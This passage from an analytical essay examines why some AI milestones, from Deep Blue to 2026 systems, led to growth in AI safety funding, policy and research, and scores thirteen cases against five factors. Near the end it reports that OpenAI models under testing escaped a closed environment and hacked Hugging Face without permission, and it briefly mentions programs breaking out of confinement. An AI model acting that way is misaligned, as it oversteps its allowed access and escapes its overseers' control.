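| Claude Mythos Preview | About 7 months ahead of trend | Action by bank regulators |
| Proofs of famous problems | For the first Millennium Prize problem, about 3 bits for optimistic experts and over 5 for sceptical ones | A new institute and some career changes |

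The thirteen cases count against the idea that a milestone sets off safety work in proportion to how wrong the forecasters were. But the cases are few and unevenly measured, so there could still be a weak link between forecast error and safety work.

The public's surprise explains growth in AI safety work better than expert forecasters' surprise does. People who don't follow AI may have expectations that are years out of date, so when something reaches them, they learn about several advances at once. Someone who first used a language model in December 2022 was reacting to all the progress since GPT-2, while Steinhardt was reacting to five months of it. The gap was still wide in the spring of 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed both groups. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take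 a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Reaching that level in 2028 would therefore not surprise the median superforecaster, but it would come nine years earlier than the median member of the public expected.

Public surprise also has limits as an explanation. Outsiders can be surprised by an achievement only if they can judge how hard it was. A machine that solves the Navier–Stokes problem may surprise fewer people than one that writes a decent letter, because most people know roughly how hard it is to write a letter and few know how hard the Navier–Stokes problem is. AlphaGo probably surprised a very large audience, but it did not bring measurable growth in AI safety work.

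People can also decline to be surprised by events they once said would alarm them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, he and most of his colleagues in computer science would have said there would be warning signs before AI took over the world, such as programs breaking out of confinement and solving Millennium Prize problems. They would have said that was the time to panic. Both have now happened, and he complains that many people respond by choosing a new sign to wait for, much as Yudkowsky predicted in 2017.

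Most of the people who changed course did so because AI progress surprised them personally, whatever the forecasting contests showed. Bengio and Hinton, for example, changed their minds when language models exceeded their private expectations. A survey median would not have shown this, yet one such person can found an organisation or change the advice a minister hears. For a treasury secretary, the relevant expectation was what he had believed about hacking before someone briefed him on Mythos.

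Funders may not need a surprise to prioritize AI risk. In 2016 Karnofsky justified making it a major priority by arguing that there was at least a 10% chance, within twenty years, of AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He said he would have given it a lower priority without that belief. A milestone could matter to such a funder by raising their estimate above their threshold, but after that, further shocks affect how urgent the work seems more than whether to fund it. The same applies to Erdil, at 20%, and Kokotajlo, at 50%.

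## Whether money and people were already waiting

The last of the five candidate factors is readiness. Milestones may matter mainly because they bring into use money, staff and ideas that people had already gathered. For instance, a minister who needs an AI policy quickly will often take one that an adviser has already written. If readiness matters this much, the same demonstration could have a large effect in one year and almost none in another.

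### Two theories of readiness

The political scientist John Kingdon developed an influential version of this idea for governments in the 1980s. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, journalists, experts and campaigners persuade others that something needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals whether or not anyone has asked for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and the balance of power. Major change happens when all three meet in a brief "policy window", and somebody usually has to attach a ready proposal to the problem before the window closes. An alarming AI system supplies the problem and may shift the public mood, but the proposal must already exist.

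McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, made a related argument about movements outside government. They were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to support a movement, so that whether one grows depends on money, labour and organisation. Sociologists had usually explained movements by their supporters' grievances, but several studies had found little connection between how deprived people were and whether they took part. One of McCarthy and Zald's examples is the older Americans who lobbied for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. They needed help with medical costs, but they formed groups only after the Medicare bill had reached Congress, when a lobbying group created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised them.

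The theory fits AI safety in one respect. Reducing the risk of human extinction would benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing towards it, so not many people will pay for it on their own. A movement with such a goal needs a few supporters who can afford to pay for everyone else.

Taken literally, though, the theory implies that milestones matter little, because people always have enough to be alarmed about. McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial and based it mainly on left-wing American organisations. The University of Wisconsin's sociology reading list *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization* describes some of their hypotheses as clearly wrong and others as quite useful. AI safety also had so few donors in its early years that one donor changing their mind could matter more than a shift in the public mood.

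### What was in place before AlphaGo

Anyone worried by Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would have had to start from nothing, because the field of AI safety barely existed.

AlphaGo's match in March 2016 followed a year of new funding and organizing around AI safety. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reviewed that year three months before the match. The Future of Life Institute had brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a safety conference, and two open letters had followed. Musk had given $10 million, the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge had received $15 million, and OpenAI had just launched with promises of $1 billion, though mostly for AI research in general. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was still gaining readers.

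Researchers' attitudes had changed too. Conn wrote that few of them worried about safety at the start of 2015, but that by December most accepted that it was better to think about it early. Shane Legg of DeepMind told a symposium that month that people should prepare before they needed the answers. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about travel to Alpha Centauri, but even he was glad that somebody was studying the ethics. Conn worked for the institute that had organised the conference and had an interest in calling the year a success, but the money and the organisations did exist before the match.

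### How Open Philanthropy came to the cause

Later in 2016, Karnofsky described in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* how he came to take AI risk seriously. It is the best account of how the field's largest funder became ready to act.

In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and met people who told him about MIRI's concerns. He found these concerns fascinating and saw no reason to assume that a powerful AI system would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and many people he spoke to thought its ideas silly. He took this to mean that the experts had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to make them.

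Karnofsky began to look more closely at MIRI in 2011, the year Watson won on *Jeopardy!* He wasn't sure afterwards why, but he suggests that GiveWell was starting to consider less proven causes and that people were asking him about donating to MIRI. He doesn't mention Watson. In 2012 he published a long case against supporting MIRI, arguing, among other things, that future AI might well work as a tool that gives people answers to act on, rather than as an agent that pursues its own goals.

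After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues had no concrete reasons for dismissing MIRI's worries, and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. By June 2014, his best guess was that useful work was not being done.

*Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and thought it repeated MIRI's arguments more clearly and carefully, so he would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him, and none of the researchers he followed used his argument about tools and agents. Open Philanthropy then sent representatives to Puerto Rico. Their reports convinced him that the strong counterarguments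 he had imagined did not exist, and by early 2015 he believed the risk was real.

Researchers' reaction to a book surprised Karnofsky most. Technical progress also influenced him, but less. The excitement about deep learning and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Atari player, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that people might struggle to see how either reached its decisions. He does not single out AlphaGo or any other system.

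The attention from the book, the open letter and Musk's gift also gave Karnofsky a reason to hesitate. Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes, and he wondered whether AI safety still qualified. During 2015 the organisation helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants and paid Daniel Dewey to survey the field, and Karnofsky came to expect advanced AI sooner. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority.

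Two months after AlphaGo's victory, AI safety was short of people rather than money. Open Philanthropy, a rich funder, was not sure that it would find very large projects to fund that year, so it promised mainly the time of its senior staff. It wanted leading AI researchers to work on the risks but thought their field gave them little reason to.

### What AlphaGo may have added

The match did come up in what these people wrote. Karnofsky listed AlphaGo as one of his four examples of progress and noted that commentators had called its play creative. He used this to argue that an ability can seem mysterious and very human without being especially hard for a machine that understands its task well.

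*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared on 21 June 2016, three months after the match. The paper turned a rather philosophical worry into five practical research problems. One is how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when its instructions mention only cleaning. The opening lists Go, computer vision, video games and self-driving cars as areas of rapid progress. Three days after the paper appeared, Open Philanthropy updated its own announcement to point to it.

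AlphaGo may have made the paper feel more urgent, but the collaboration behind it probably began earlier. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were the advisers Karnofsky had consulted most. By early May they had spent several months working on a list of the kinds of reasoning that AI still could not do, and three other young researchers had joined them along the way.

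The growth of DeepMind's safety team is somewhat better evidence that people moved. In June 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published a method for interrupting a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. AI Impacts found three or four safety researchers at the company at the end of that year. In November 2017, a DeepMind paper that set out simple tests for unsafe behaviour had eight authors. That growth came within two years of the match against Lee Sedol, and winning it must have helped DeepMind to recruit. But Legg had called AI the century's greatest risk in 2011, and given his views and Google's money, DeepMind would probably have hired safety researchers anyway.

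The largest grant of the period, Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, is more obviously connected to people the funder knew at OpenAI than to AI's progress in Go. Amodei, one of the funder's technical advisers, was working at OpenAI by then.

### A funder lost in the month ChatGPT came out

OpenAI released ChatGPT at a bad time for AI safety philanthropy, 19 days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022.

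FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the fund had awarded $160 million across all its causes by September. When FTX collapsed, the fund's leaders resigned together and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants.

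McAleese estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* that about $32 million of the $160 million, or a fifth, went to AI safety between February and August. If the fund had kept to its first-year plans in 2023 and given AI safety the same share, AI safety would have received between $20 million and $200 million. McAleese puts the 2023 total for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund at about $30 million, so even the low figure would have made FTX one of the three largest donors.

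The $32 million included $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's research on alignment theory. Levine later spoke to mathematicians in Cambridge about AI safety. Another $250,000 went to AI Impacts for its survey of when researchers expected AI to outperform people. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports a larger total of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 organisations connected with AI, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic.

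FTX's collapse probably hid some growth in other donors' giving, which is partly why total philanthropy could look flat in 2023. Tallinn's fund gave roughly $18 million in 2022 and $33 million in 2023 (the second figure is from Manifund). Tallinn may have been responding to ChatGPT, replacing money lost when FTX collapsed, or both.

In 2023 people were waiting for money, and the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, had plenty of it but too few staff to give it away. Lightspeed Grants, a new scheme that Tallinn mainly funded, had about $5 million to give and received around 600 applications. Some applicants had probably lost FTX grants, so the number of applications is a poor measure of ChatGPT's effect. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety, and she said that all its AI teams were understaffed.

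Some cryptocurrency money had arrived earlier and did not depend on FTX. McAleese notes that the Future of Life Institute received a donation worth $665 million in 2021, about twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by the end of 2024. The pause letter cannot have cost the institute much to write, but few other groups could so easily have afforded to keep campaigning afterwards.

### Who was ready in government

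Governments have their own money. In 2023 they needed people who understood the problem and a proposal they could carry out, which may be why they could act while philanthropists were still hiring.

Britain was unusually well placed to expand AI safety work. DeepMind had its headquarters in London, FHI was in Oxford, and the national AI strategy of September 2021 had already promised to take the long-term risk of misaligned artificial general intelligence seriously. The promise was one sentence in a document mostly about economic growth, though, and in March 2023 ministers still preferred light-touch oversight of AI by existing regulators. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the British government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, which people had come to describe as a threat to humanity.

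The government easily found people already involved in AI for its taskforce. Ian Hogarth, whom it chose as leader, was a technology investor who had co-written a yearly report on AI since 2018 and had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a race to build "God-like AI". Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center joined the advisory board.

A proposal for experts to test the most advanced models was also ready, and governments could adopt it without waiting for a new law. Christiano's centre had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and acquiring resources, before OpenAI released it. Safety researchers had developed this kind of testing for their own reasons, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

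The United States had experienced people too. Jason Matheny went to work in the White House in 2021. He had been the first director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose launch Open Philanthropy had funded. Christiano became head of safety at the American institute in 2024. But such people are easy to pick out in hindsight. If governments had responded to ChatGPT with a plan for retraining workers, one could have found advisers who had recommended that for years.

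Being ready did not guarantee success. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) recalls that policy organisations saw an opportunity after ChatGPT and worked hard to use it. Almost two years later, he thought it had been too small for their ambitions. AI companies were also ready, and had more resources. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society groups did in 2023.

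DeepSeek R1 shows how much politics can matter. On 20 January 2025, the day the model came out, Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Safety groups had more staff and money than when ChatGPT appeared, but the new administration wanted American AI to move faster, and R1 gave it another reason to want that.

Some people saw a new policy window in 2026. According to the same essay, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, briefly drew policymakers' attention, though the writer thinks they worried about the wrong risks. In a survey that February, leaders in AI safety had named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priority. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), writing on behalf of OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements. A company that expects regulation has good reasons to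 help write it, so OpenAI's support may reflect how likely new rules have become as much as how worried the company is.

### New money in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the largest funder was explaining its growth by what AI could do. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grants wrote in September that many experts now thought AI might transform the world within a few years. The writer had moved the same way, largely because of four things:

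- rapid progress in what AI systems could do;
- the rise of AI agents that write software;
- AI companies' unprecedented growth in revenue;
- the writer's own daily use of AI.

None of these is a single event. The mention of daily use suggests that direct experience can influence a funder as well as the public, though by then the writer had been leading grants in the field for 18 months and was already interested.

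Berger had given a similar account in March, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He admitted that he was at first somewhat sceptical of work on AI risk. Each year he had half expected progress to slow down, but it had not. People who expected advanced AI soon had made better predictions than he had.

Berger also said that early in 2025 his technical team decided that more capable models had made safety experiments easier to do. The team thought a lack of promising research ideas had been holding the field back, but that the main limits were now money and talent. It invited proposals and more than tripled its giving in a year, to $157 million. AI progress could therefore increase safety funding by creating better projects to fund, even if it didn't alarm anyone.

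In March Berger warned that his organisation's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Six months later it was on course to nearly triple. Mythos and several of the mathematical proofs came out in between and may have contributed. But the staff had also spent the spring speeding up grant approvals, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder had been short of staff, so it may have been able to give more just because each person could handle more grants.

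Coefficient Giving also hurried because it expected many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it wanted them to grow before the money arrived. It committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. It also began looking for people to found more organisations, with single grants that could exceed $200 million.

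Berger expects the AI boom to produce much of the new philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society cope with risks from AI. Tallinn first became rich through Skype and Moskovitz through Facebook, but both invested early in Anthropic. A milestone that raises the value of AI companies can therefore increase the money available for safety without changing any donor's beliefs.

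This route creates a conflict of interest, since people who are paid to criticise AI companies may be paid with money from those companies. In response, the Astralis Foundation, a European funder, takes no money from the major companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity companies but normally donates its shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial stake in the policies its grantees recommend.

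### What brought people into the field

Surveys provide little evidence about which milestones led people to work on AI safety. They more often measure which arguments people find convincing. The organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of short research competitions, asked 70 people roughly what had converted them. In a reply to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, they offered to share the results privately.

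The best evidence on AI researchers comes from interviews about AI risk that Vael Gates held with around 100 of them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that they preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical arguments. That helps explain the importance of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave researchers such material in 2016.

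Training programmes have better numbers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to a side project by students connected with Stanford, which became MATS. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Berger, who discloses that his wife works at MATS, writes that it now runs several groups a year of around 100 people and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, which would mean roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications for 100 places. MATS reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

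If these numbers are about right, far more people want to enter the field than it can train. Yet Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them. Both could be true if the field is short of experienced researchers, managers and grantmakers. They take years to train, so a milestone can't quickly add to their number, even if it attracts thousands of applicants in a few months.

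Newcomers also need someone to turn to. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who had argued about AI risk for years, describes how professors with as much experience in AI as the writer began to ask what they should do about human extinction. The writer recalls that mainstream researchers had earlier accepted AI safety only in a sanitised version that left out extinction. That version may have misled people about the writer's real concern, but because of it the professors knew whom to ask.

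### Did earlier milestones create the readiness?

Readiness is partly a delayed effect of earlier breakthroughs. AlexNet, for example, helped draw Dario Amodei into AI years before he co-founded Anthropic. If readiness were only a delayed effect, it would be a much less interesting explanation.

But much of this readiness had causes other than AI breakthroughs. MIRI and FHI opened long before deep learning succeeded, and their founders were responding to arguments about hypothetical machines. Moskovitz and Tallinn made their first fortunes outside AI. The worry behind *Superintelligence* was decades old, although deep learning may have made the book's readers more receptive. FTX's money came from a cryptocurrency boom and disappeared for reasons unrelated to AI.

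Explaining growth by readiness can also become circular, because anyone who knows that a milestone set off growth can find some group that was ready for it. A fair test has to measure readiness before the milestone. In November 2022 an observer could have counted about 400 people in the field, one big funder short of staff and another that had just collapsed. That observer might reasonably have predicted a weak response from philanthropy, which is what happened in 2023. The strength of the government response would have been harder to predict, since it depended on a few advisers and on politicians who had not yet shown much interest.

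This theory fits the Mathematical Olympiad result less well. In July 2025 the field had more money and people than ever before, so the result should have set off a large response, but nobody has traced one to it. One possible reason is that funders were already expanding about as fast as their staff could manage, which left little idle money to spend in response to another milestone.

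## Testing the factors together, and rival explanations

Each of the five factors has at least one milestone that does not fit it. Deep Blue had the public's attention, GPT-3 looked general, and AlphaFold 2 arrived when the safety field had money and staff, yet governments did nothing about AI safety after any of them. A factor could still matter if it works only in combination with others. Checking this requires scoring all thirteen milestones on the same scale.

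### Scoring the milestones

The scores follow these rules:

- **Attention:** yes if the milestone led the general news for days or drew an audience of millions; partial if general news outlets covered it more briefly.
- **Direct use:** yes if almost anyone could try the system; partial if interested outsiders could get it but most people could not.
- **Generality:** yes if most observers saw the system do many kinds of task; partial if they disagreed or if only specialists saw a wider meaning.
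- **Surprise:** yes if the milestone came at least three years early or carried at least 3 bits of surprise; partial if it was a smaller surprise or if estimates conflict.
- **Readiness:** yes if funders could give tens of millions of dollars and organisations existed to spend it; partial if the field had only a few million dollars a year.

For the responses, "yes" means the milestone was a trigger for that audience. "Partial" means the growth was narrow or the link is weak. "Open" means no linked growth has appeared but the two years are not over. A question mark means data are missing or another milestone followed too soon.

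| Milestone | Attention | Direct use | Generality | Surprise | Readiness | Public concern | Governments | Funders | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Yes | No | No | No | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Watson | Yes | No | Partial | No | No | ? | No | No | No |
| AlexNet | No | No | No | Partial | No | ? | No | No | No |
| DQN | No | No | Partial | ? | Partial | ? | No | No | No |
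| AlphaGo | Yes | No | Partial | Partial | Partial | ? | No | No | No |
| GPT-3 | Partial | Partial | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | No | No | Partial (technical) |
| AlphaFold 2 | Partial | Partial | No | ? | Yes | ? | No | No | No |
| Minerva | No | No | Partial | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes (policy) |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Open | Open | Open |
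| Olympiad gold | Partial | No | Partial | Yes | Yes | No | Open | Open | Open |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Partial | No | Partial | Partial | Yes | No | Partial | Open | Open |
| Proofs of famous problems | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | Partial | Partial |

Many of the partial scores are judgement calls. Watson gets a partial score for generality because it answered questions on almost any subject, although most viewers treated it as entertainment. GPT-3 gets one under researchers because the evidence connecting it to new organisations is good for Anthropic but weak for most of the others.

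### Necessary and sufficient factors

In 1987 the sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis for data sets like this one, which have too few cases for ordinary statistics. The method treats each case as a combination of factors and identifies which combinations go with the outcome. A factor is *necessary* if every triggering milestone has it, and *sufficient* if no ignored milestone does. The original version allows only yes or no, so the strict reading below counts "partial" as no.

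**Governments.** ChatGPT with GPT-4 is the only clear trigger. It had attention, direct use, generality and readiness, so all four factors pass the test for being necessary. This is weak evidence, because when there is only one trigger, every factor it has will pass. The field was ready for eight of the thirteen milestones, so a milestone picked at random would have had readiness 62% of the time. If the bank regulators' response to Mythos also counts as a trigger, and partial scores count as yes, direct use no longer passes.

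A single counterexample shows that a factor is not sufficient. Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo all drew attention, but that was not enough to set off growth in AI safety work. GPT-3 combined generality with readiness, and governments still ignored it. Direct use has no counterexample yet, but only because ChatGPT is the one widely available system whose two-year period has ended.

DeepSeek R1's two years end in January 2027. On the strict reading, it has the same scores as ChatGPT, so if no growth can be traced to it by then, attention, direct use, generality and readiness are not sufficient even together. The usual conclusion would be that the table omits a factor, possibly the change of American president or the loss of novelty since ChatGPT.

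**Funders.** No milestone clearly set off growth in philanthropy, so no factor can be tested for necessity. ChatGPT had four of the five factors and giving barely changed in 2023, so those four were not sufficient to make donors act quickly, though the collapse of FTX may have hidden some of the response. A more generous reading counts both ChatGPT and the 2026 proofs as triggers, but both score at least partial on all five factors, so the necessity test rules out no factor.

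**Researchers.** GPT-3 is the only breakthrough before 2026 that may have triggered growth in technical research. If it did, technical research can grow without wide public attention or general access. Generality and readiness may still be necessary, and it is unknown how surprising GPT-3 was. But ChatGPT also had generality and readiness, and the number of new technical organisations hardly rose after it. Either these two factors are not sufficient, or the field was already growing about as fast as it could. ChatGPT is again the only trigger for policy research, and the results match those for governments, partly because some of the new policy organisations are government offices.

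### Thirteen cases and 32 combinations

Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways. Thirteen milestones can cover at most 13 of these, leaving at least 19 unseen, and they cover fewer because many milestones share a combination. On the strict reading, which counts missing forecasts as no surprise, the milestones cover only six combinations.

| Factors with a full yes | Milestones |
|---|---|
| None | AlexNet, DQN |
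| Attention | Deep Blue, Watson, AlphaGo |
| Readiness | AlphaFold 2, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Generality and readiness | GPT-3 |
| Surprise and readiness | Minerva, Olympiad gold, proofs of famous problems |
| Everything except surprise | ChatGPT and GPT-4, DeepSeek R1 |

The other 26 combinations have no case. Counting partial scores as yes raises the number of observed combinations to nine, leaving 23 empty. Nobody knows, for example, what would follow a famous, general system that arrived when the field was ready but that the public could not use.

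Attention and direct use are especially hard to separate because no milestone had direct use without attention, though the reverse was true of three. Such a case is hard to imagine, since a product that a hundred million people use becomes news. The closest example is the GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold before ChatGPT, which almost anyone could pay to use but few people did.

The results also depend on individual scores. GPT-3's writing samples spread widely online, and raising its attention score from partial to yes would again make attention something technical research might need. The political scientist Simon Hug has used simulations to show how easily measurement errors can distort this method's results.

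### Why similar events can end differently

Even perfect scores might not predict a response, because people watch one another before they act. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the example of a hundred people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person will join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

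If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

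In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state that a riot reaches everyone only if, for every number *L* from 0 to 99, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or less. This condition fails in the altered crowd at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

The same model could apply to telling colleagues that AI might kill everyone. Two equally alarming breakthroughs could then have very different effects, depending on whether one particular professor happened to be willing to speak second. The model also shows how a minor event could get the credit for a large change. Suppose a minor event makes everyone in the stalled crowd slightly bolder, lowering every threshold by one. The two people who were waiting for two others now need only one, and the riot spreads to the whole square.

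Real people are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed thresholds with a probability of joining:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

Here *T* is a person's threshold, *L* is the number already rioting out of a hundred, and *m* sets how closely people stick to their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, a person whose threshold is 2 and who sees one rioter joins about 45% of the time. The altered crowd has two such people, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them joins in the next round, not counting the chance that someone else does. A little randomness therefore made the outcomes more predictable. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so a handful of donors may be closer to Granovetter's fragile crowd than thousands of AI researchers are.

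This is only an illustration, because Granovetter's paper included no empirical test and nobody has fitted the model to the growth of AI safety. That would require knowing how many colleagues each researcher or minister needed to see speak up before doing so themselves. The public warnings of spring 2023 would look much like a cascade even if everyone who spoke up had reacted separately to GPT-4.

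### Was it steady growth all along?

Breakthroughs may also not have caused the growth that the five factors are meant to explain. If AI safety grew at a constant percentage rate, there would always be a recent breakthrough to credit for it. A field growing this way adds few organisations while it is small and many once it is large, which can look like a sudden take-off. The curve that McAleese fitted to the number of technical organisations rises by 24% a year, doubling about every 3.2 years.

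The founding dates allow a rough check that avoids the flaw in the yearly headcounts. If growth were a constant 24% a year, the number of new organisations should also rise by 24% a year. The list has 2 new technical organisations for 2018 and 2019, which implies about 4 for 2021 and 2022 (2 × 1.24³), or about 8 if the starting figure is doubled to allow for groups missing from the list. There were 23. Growth of 24% a year from 23 implies about 35 for 2023 and 2024, but there were 25, so the number of new technical groups jumped and then levelled off.

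Steady growth does not explain the rise in new policy organisations well either. There were 6 new ones in 2021 and 2022. Growth at the same rate would have produced about 9 in the next two years, but there were 18. The numbers are small, but the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards did not continue a gradual earlier rise. Steady growth explains technical headcount better, since headcount stayed fairly close to its earlier trend.

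Monthly figures for job applications, grant proposals and new organisations would help show whether milestones affect growth in AI safety work. If they do, the growth rate should rise after ChatGPT but not after AlphaFold 2. If growth is simply exponential, the rate should stay the same after both releases. A forecast made before the next big release would be better evidence than any curve fitted afterwards.

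### Did papers and workshops do the work?

In his 2026 memoir, David Krueger, an AI researcher who joined the field in the early years of deep learning, credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference with making the subject legitimate. His account of 2016 also mentions the founding of OpenAI but gives AlphaGo no role. Karnofsky similarly attributes his own change of mind to how researchers received a book.

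Krueger's evidence is as much about how other researchers treated him as about what they believed. Before 2016 they sometimes mocked him openly. Afterwards, when he told a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, the stranger would say "That's cool" and describe their own work on another topic. He felt that they thought he was in a cult and wanted to change the subject politely. It was the first time he believed that concern about extinction was becoming mainstream, and he was disappointed, then and again later.

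Papers may therefore have made the work acceptable without persuading many people to do it. Krueger himself says the next big change came from technology, when AI researchers saw from large language models that the problems were real. Krueger recalls that Bengio, for example, moved early on from dismissing the worry to calling it valid but not pressing, something a few people should think about. Bengio changed his own work only after ChatGPT was released.

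This is one man's memory of the conferences he attended, and he had a stake in the argument. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because *Concrete Problems* opened by pointing to recent progress, including in Go. Looking at what new researchers chose to study would help. If papers drew people into the field, newcomers after 2016 should have taken up the five problems in *Concrete Problems* and cited it as their starting point. If systems drew them in, they should have worked on whatever system had just become famous. The safety of language models is now among the largest categories of technical work on McAleese's list, which favours the explanation based on systems. But most AI researchers study language models, so safety researchers might have turned to them anyway.

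### Gradual progress

A more serious rival explanation for the years since 2024 is that no single event mattered much. AI models got better at reasoning, then at writing software by themselves for hours, and people who used them every week gradually changed their minds. Coefficient Giving explains its recent growth this way.

Gradual progress could also explain why funding and public concern diverged in 2025 and 2026. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares recent AI progress to a racing car seen from the trackside, where 400 miles an hour looks much like 150. Someone who follows AI closely can see how large each month's advance is, while someone who glances at the headlines sees only that there is another new model. Grantmakers and researchers would then keep revising their views while the public's stayed the same, which roughly matches the polls and budgets.

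However, gradual progress poorly explains why governments acted in 2023. Language models had improved throughout 2021 and 2022 without any minister announcing a taskforce, and then several governments acted within eight months of one another. The pause letter even used GPT-4 as the limit above which training should pause. Researchers who trace causes within a single case call this kind of evidence a "smoking gun" because it would be hard to explain if GPT-4 had played no part.

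Growth in the later years is harder to interpret because donors' wealth may also affect it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links a possible $40 billion a year in new giving to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Safety funding could therefore follow capability month by month simply because share prices rise with capability. Comparing donors whose wealth comes from AI with other donors could test this. Gradual persuasion should increase giving in both groups, whereas rising share prices should mostly increase it in the first. Dated internal memos would also help. If they show that grantmakers raised their budgets a little after every model release, gradual progress is the better explanation. If budgets rose after only two or three releases, the five factors are still needed to explain why those releases had an effect and the others did not.

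### Do incidents move people more than capability?

All thirteen milestones demonstrate what AI can do, but in July 2026 the public learned about something AI had done without permission. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI models under internal testing broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models. OpenAI's staff had not told the models to do this and did not know about it for several days.

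The hack was close to the scenario that safety researchers had described for years. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, the writer says that the idea of a model escaping from a laboratory test had seemed ridiculous until then. Yudkowsky's arguments had convinced the writer in 2022, but the writer did little about it because "it didn't feel that real". After the hack, the writer came to see serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds. This is the clearest testimony that an incident made the risk feel real when arguments and capable models had not. However, the writer already worked for an AI safety organisation, so the hack did not add them to the field.

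Politicians also responded. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands for information from OpenAI in September. At the end of that month, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI". Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers should not pay for damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) adds that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI the day before the hearing. The group asked for a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers, but did not ask for money.

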